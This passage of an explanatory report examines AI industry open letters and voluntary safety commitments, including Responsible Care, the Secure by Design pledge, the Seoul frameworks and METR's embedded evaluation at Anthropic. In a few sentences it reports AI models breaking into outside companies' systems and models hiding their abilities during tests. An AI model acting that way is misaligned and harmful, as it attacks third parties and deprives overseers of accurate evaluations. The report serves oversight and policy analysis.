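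Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Such a delay is substantial for Anthropic, which could lose a good part of its lead, but it is small for the world as a whole because frontier AI keeps advancing if even one company continues developing it.

### What a letter gives people to use

One argument for these letters is that they can create common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something and also knows that everyone else knows it. Suppose the chief scientists of four labs would each accept a slowdown if the other three did, but none proposes it because each assumes the others would refuse. If all four sign the same public text, each can see that the others share the worry. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave this reason for signing in July, saying the statement would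 help to "establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

The events of September fit this account. Six weeks after the statement, the heads of three competing companies said that AI should slow down, and Amodei used the statement's phrase. But the July signers had revealed only that they wanted the option to slow down, so someone who intended to race until the last moment could also have signed. Amodei's essay and the replies to it showed more, because they were about slowing down now.

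A letter can also make it safer to speak. Nearly half the signers of the 2024 letter signed anonymously. In the July 2026 statement, 76 signers added personal comments, and some went well beyond the text. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it. An employee takes little risk by saying this when the company has endorsed the statement and its chief scientist has signed. A signature is therefore weaker evidence of an employee's conviction than Kokotajlo's refusal was. The statement also may not have caused the new openness. The break-in at Hugging Face had given people at every lab something to talk about, and their bosses may have become more tolerant before the statement existed.

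Finally, a letter can give lawmakers wording to use. Von der Leyen's use of the extinction-risk statement is the clearest case, and it probably worked because the statement was one sentence long and had eminent signatories. But quoting a sentence is far from passing a law, and legislators can't do much with one that doesn't say who should do what. The requests in the "right to warn" letter were specific enough to compare with California's law clause by clause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined principles for legislation, including a limit on how quickly companies may use new models to build better ones, which gives Congress more to work with than the July statement did.

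### Cover for carrying on

Critics suspect that such letters help AI companies more than they restrain them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. He doubts that the industry should police itself. Musk had reason to want a pause in 2023 because he was behind. Anthropic's lead gave it a reason to want one in 2026, since a joint slowdown would tend to preserve the existing order, and Amodei presented it partly as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

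*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest stock market debut on record. Eleven days later, the company announced that it would delay training its latest model, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading proves little, but if investors reward a company for caution, a modest delay is not much of a sacrifice.

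None of this shows that anyone treated the labs more leniently because their leaders had signed the letters. The closest case is the White House accord, which Sacks cited as evidence that the companies were taking responsibility. A politician who opposes regulation can use such a text as a reason not to legislate. But Trump had rejected a slowdown before the accord existed, and he is unlikely to have pushed for a strict law without it.

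The evidence that letters bring attention without obligation is stronger. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Three years later, Basu notes, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, Altman's signature was not enough to get the warnings taken seriously inside his own company. He hadn't broken his word, because the statement didn't commit him to anything.

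Häggström (2026) says in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that even Amodei's new steps are far too small. If Anthropic loses control of its models after six more generations, he calculates, a 14-day wait for each would gain only 84 days. Amodei wants a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days but won't adopt it alone. Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do, which would make asking everyone to slow down an excuse for not stopping.

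Amodei replies in effect that stopping would leave the technology to less careful developers, including authoritarian states, and that a leading company can influence the others to adopt safer practices. Both arguments depend on how rivals respond. If Anthropic delays for six weeks and OpenAI and Google follow its example, everyone gains time. If they use those six weeks to overtake Anthropic, Häggström could still say that one fewer company was racing, but Amodei would find it much harder to justify a second delay to his shareholders.

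## What companies' public commitments have delivered in software and AI

A company can commit resources that no engineer controls alone, and an engineer's pledge stops affecting her employer when she changes jobs. But a company's leaders can also change its promises. In July 2023, OpenAI said that over the next four years it would give a new team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of the team's heads had left. Insiders told Fortune that the company had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and never delivered the promised share.

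Whether a company keeps a promise depends mostly on whether anyone would notice a breach and what the consequences would be. Employees may feel uncomfortable about breaking the promise, but the people in charge can overrule them, as Google's leaders did when they dropped the company's rule against weapons.

### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

The best measurements of what companies' public commitments deliver come from the chemical industry. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of over 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

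None of the practices set a level of pollution. Members promised "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", for example, but King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association said it would expel persistent offenders but had never done so. One reason was antitrust law, which limits how far competitors can punish each other for breaking a joint agreement.

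King and Lenox tested the programme using the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file. They covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity and predicted each factory's emissions from its size and line of business. A factory that emitted 130 units when they predicted 100 scored poorly, even if it was too small to pollute much. They compared how fast members and non-members improved from year to year. Some of their models also allowed for lasting, unmeasured differences between companies.

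They found no evidence that members of Responsible Care improved faster, and in some of their estimates members improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to join. They had the most to gain from looking like everyone else, and joining didn't oblige them to become cleaner. Signers of the IMF treaty, by contrast, were already behaving better before they signed.

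Members were supposed to help their suppliers and customers improve, so some of the benefit may have reached non-members. The industry as a whole was getting cleaner, but Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

Two later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger had mixed results. In one, covering 1988 to 2001, they estimated that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. In the other, they estimated that joining cut accidents by about two-thirds. The difference may be due to visibility, since explosions make the news, whereas a member that failed to reduce its emissions risked little more than criticism from other chief executives at a meeting.

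The industry eventually added outside checks. By 2002 its representatives were telling critics that they had replaced the old codes with a new management system and introduced a mandatory security programme with "third-party verification". They later required outside certification of the management system. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King, citing a federal report, says his research with Lenox helped bring about improvements. He argues that successful programmes need impartial checks on members, as well as pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

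There is much less evidence about how the audits affected pollution. An auditor certifies a management system by confirming that the company has a process for setting and reviewing targets. The company can pass with modest targets, so certification only partly addresses the problem that King and Lenox found.

### The Secure by Design pledge

The software industry's closest equivalent is the Secure by Design pledge from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In May 2024, 68 companies signed it, including Microsoft, Google and Cisco, and more than 250 had signed by early 2025. Signers promised to work towards seven goals within a year. The goals are more specific than the chemical industry's practices, but some are much easier for outsiders to check than others.

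| Goal | What an outsider could check |
| --- | --- |
| More use of multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) | Mostly the company's own figures |
| Fewer default passwords | The products themselves |
| Fewer flaws of at least one common type | Public records of flaws, though companies may not find or report them all |
| More customers installing security updates | Mostly the company's own figures |
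| A published policy that lets outsiders look for flaws and report them | Whether the policy is online |
| Prompt and complete public records of serious flaws | The records, where the flaw is known |
| Better evidence for customers investigating a break-in | The products and their manuals |

CISA's pledge was not legally binding and included no outside audit. The agency asked companies to document their progress publicly, but companies that made no progress on a goal were encouraged only to tell the agency what they had tried. The public reports would therefore mostly describe successes.

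Some of those successes would have happened without the pledge. Amazon announced in October 2023, seven months before it signed, that it would start requiring multi-factor authentication for its cloud customers' most powerful accounts in 2024. Failures are also hard to interpret. In January 2025 Ivanti, one of the first signers, disclosed that hackers were exploiting a buffer overflow in its remote-access software. Companies know how to prevent this type of flaw, but Ivanti had promised only to work on reducing such flaws, so one serious case doesn't show that it broke its promise.

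Public records of software flaws could provide better evidence. They list the company and usually the type of flaw, so a researcher could compare signers with similar companies before and after May 2024. But signers also promised to report flaws more fully, so a company that kept this promise could appear to become less secure.

### Scoring the White House commitments

For AI, the most thorough check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which gave sixteen companies scores from 13.3% to 83.3%. The companies had made eight commitments in 2023 and 2024, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and labelling AI-generated content. The researchers split these into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had an outside team attack its models to find weaknesses. A company got a point for each question if its own public documents, up to the end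 of 2024, showed that it had taken the action in question.

The companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest and Apple lowest. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading developers, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Apple signed in July 2024, a year after the first companies, so it had only five months to act before the researchers' cutoff.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need to copy it. The average was 17%, or 8 of the 48 points available across three questions and sixteen companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned the 8 points between them, and the other eleven companies earned none.

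These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and companies have good reason not to publish how they protect their model weights, since the details could help thieves. Some signers mostly used other companies' models and had few weights of their own to protect. The researchers acknowledge both problems and recommend that future commitments fit each company's business. But a low score is still useful if companies can get credit for a promise without showing that they kept it.

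Some of the most widespread practices, such as having staff attack a model before release, were already common at leading labs in 2023, so those labs would probably have earned some of their points without signing. The researchers suggest that six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report on what they changed because of it.

Outsiders can't do even this much with a text they haven't seen. In September 2026, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish a newer voluntary framework on AI security (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

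### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. Each framework had to set out what level of risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. If it couldn't do this for a model, the company promised not to develop or deploy it.

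By March 2025, the evaluator METR had counted twelve companies with published frameworks, all of them among the twenty signers. That 60% rate overstates how many followed through. xAI had published only a draft by the Paris summit, and it took about six months to finish after saying it would do so within three. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so they had nothing new to do. At most nine of the other seventeen signers published one.

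Even so, the Seoul promise is more likely than most in this report to have changed conduct. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42, an Emirati company, all published their frameworks in the weeks around the Paris summit. Five companies are unlikely to have chosen that moment independently. They may have published something eventually anyway, but the deadline probably made them do it sooner.

Publishing a framework is easier than following it when that becomes difficult. Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, included a promise to pause training if its models became too capable for its safety measures. In May 2025, about a week before releasing the first model that needed a stricter level of security, Anthropic narrowed that level so that its security measures no longer had to protect against some employees with sophisticated means of stealing the weights. In February 2026 it dropped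 the firm promise to pause, and its leaders said instead that they would consider delaying if Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and the risk of catastrophe was significant. The same revision strengthened the framework in other ways, adding promises of regular public reports on the risks of its models and outside reviews of them.

OpenAI's revisions are just as mixed. In April 2025 it dropped mass persuasion from the dangers its framework had to cover, and said it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It also began tracking new dangers, such as models that hide their abilities during tests. By November 2026, after its models had broken into other companies' systems, OpenAI required a review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

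Companies have loosened their commitments mostly because of competition, and tightened them mostly because of accidents or new evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI have both made some of their safeguards depend on what other developers do. This resembles a conditional pledge, except that each company decides for itself whether its rivals have met the condition.

### Has Anthropic let the evaluators in?

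In his September 2026 essay calling for AI to slow down, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models. ABC News reports that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and that Altman promised OpenAI would follow.

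Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the break-in at Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Evaluators who see only the finished model also can't tell whether the company properly monitors its own staff's use of it. Apollo's argument is good, though its business is testing models and it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit from a move to embedded evaluators.

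Anthropic has done the main thing it promised. On 15 October, 33 days after the essay, it announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). The team's six members had workspace and equipment at the company, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR published two assessments on 5 November.

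Part of this was under way before the promise. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff began working at Anthropic on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay. METR had also been reviewing the company's risk reports since earlier in the year. The promise may still have widened METR's access, and reversing that promise now would be awkward.

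METR was willing to disagree with Anthropic, its host. In May, METR (2026) published a review that found part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected the company to revise the text. In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models it examined posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)).

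The access also exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that in the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company considered more than two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement wasn't false, but "about two" would have been more informative. Nobody outside the company could have pointed this out without access to the private report.

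The public can't see most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic used its right to have non-public information removed, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster, which is a reasonable concern, especially for a company that wants AI to slow down. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on it, so readers can at least tell whether the findings rest on evidence they can't see.

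*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Gyges adds that METR is too small for the job and that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, which METR discloses. For the autumn assessment, METR put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models.

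METR can't order Anthropic to stop anything, as this criticism says, but that doesn't make its presence worthless. It can tell the public when the company's account of itself is too favorable, and it did so within two months. A larger evaluator might not be more independent. On 18 September, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic acknowledged that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation or what evaluators should be allowed to see.

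It is too early to judge whether "ongoing" is accurate, since METR's assessment covered eleven weeks and ended on 29 October. It also focused mainly on how fast Anthropic's AI was improving, so it provides little evidence about whether evaluators can verify day-to-day safety practices. A harder test will come if evaluators find a serious incident that Anthropic would rather not disclose.

### How a voluntary promise gains legal force

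The White House accord of September 2026 calls for both an internal team and an outside auditor to check a company's safety controls. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The outside auditor is an improvement on the original Responsible Care program, but reports to a committee of the company's own directors, and the accord sets no penalty if they ignore the auditor.

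However, a voluntary promise can have legal consequences. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC accused Facebook of breaking its promises about privacy, and in 2012 the company agreed to an order that forbade further deception. Facebook paid no fine at that point, but in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating the order.

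The FTC may try something similar with AI. In October 2026, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. The FTC would have a stronger case against a company that falsely told customers it had run a particular test than against one that said it took safety seriously. Lawyers know this, so enforcement could encourage companies to make vaguer promises.

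Some legislators have responded to that problem by making such commitments compulsory. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers still write the framework themselves, but the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is a small sum for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and being sued by the state for breaking its own safety rules might hurt it more than the penalty.

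Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose AI have had duties under the European Union's AI Act, and they can sign a voluntary code of practice to show how they meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that signed the safety and security chapter have to send their safety frameworks, and any later changes, to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaking the law, including those that didn't sign the code, such as Meta.

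Contracts can make commitments like these enforceable for individual customers. Suppose a hospital buys software from a company that signed the Secure by Design pledge. If the company takes six months to fix a dangerous flaw, the hospital can complain that it broke the spirit of the pledge. But if the contract requires the company to fix such flaws within 30 days or refund a tenth of the price, the hospital can demand the refund. A big customer can insist on a clause like this, which gives the company a reason to fix flaws quickly for everyone.

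All of these routes depend on somebody finding out that a company broke its promise. The public learned that OpenAI's safety team hadn't received the computing power it was promised because insiders spoke to a reporter. California's whistleblower protections might not cover someone who reports a broken promise about a budget. Now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, investors can sue it over false statements that affected their decisions, and its staff can report such statements to American securities regulators, who pay rewards for information that leads to large penalties.

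### Two promises compared

The table compares one of the vaguest promises of 2023 with Anthropic's promise about evaluators on the four features that should make a promise harder to break.

| | Sixteen companies: "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" | Anthropic: "ongoing, employee-like access" for evaluators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specific act | No | Mostly, though "employee-like" leaves room for argument |
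| Visible breach | No | Yes if evaluators leave or complain, less so if staff quietly withhold things |
| Real penalty | None | No fixed penalty, but embarrassment and perhaps a deception case |
| Cost to withdrawing | Almost none | Public criticism, but no legal barrier |

The researchers who scored the White House commitments had to decide, yes or no, whether each company had empowered its trust and safety team. Suppose a company cuts that team from 40 people to 25 and gives the remaining 25 the power to delay a product by a week. The company could honestly say it had empowered the team, and the 15 people who lost their jobs could honestly disagree. The company could earn the point with suitable documents whichever side was right.

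If Anthropic took away METR's laptops next month, by contrast, METR could announce it the same day. Journalists would quote Amodei's essay, and his rivals would have an excuse to deny evaluators access too. The prospect of that might well be enough to make Anthropic keep its promise while access is merely inconvenient, but perhaps not if evaluators were about to publish something that could cost the company a $10 billion contract.

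OpenAI's promise fell between these two. The company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by a certain date, a precise amount that nobody outside could measure. The precision helped only after insiders came forward, because a reporter could then compare their accounts with an exact figure.

### When revising a promise is honest

Companies reply that fixed promises soon become outdated in such a fast-changing field, and they have a point. In July 2023 the White House limited its commitments to models more powerful than the best then available, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. By September it had changed the limit to models more powerful than each company's own best. Under the July wording, the commitments would not have applied to a company that never built a model more powerful than GPT-4. Similarly, a company bound to its original 2023 safety plan would now be testing for some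 of the wrong dangers.

Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause. Its leaders had hoped that other companies would adopt matching rules and that governments would then make those rules compulsory. Neither happened on the scale they wanted, and they argued that stopping alone would mainly let less careful developers take the lead. They may have meant the promise when they made it in 2023 and still have come to believe in 2026 that keeping it would do harm.

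But a company that wanted to escape a promise for financial reasons would give the same explanation, so outsiders can look at the timing instead. When a company loosens a rule a year before it would apply, the loss from keeping it is still hypothetical, and critics have time to object. Anthropic loosened its security standard a week before a release in 2025, when it already knew what it would lose by keeping it. The change may still have been sensible, since few organisations can fully protect themselves against a skilled employee, but Anthropic could have said that when it wrote the rule.

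In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) accepts that companies must sometimes be able to loosen their rules, because otherwise they would never write strict ones. He wants the bar for doing so to be much higher, especially when a release is pending, and wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count. This would sometimes make a company do something pointless, but it would also show that the company keeps a rule even when doing so hurts its interests. Nobody can learn that if the company loosens the rule whenever it disagrees with it.

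California's law partly addresses this. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of the change. A company can therefore loosen a rule and release a model before it has to disclose the change.
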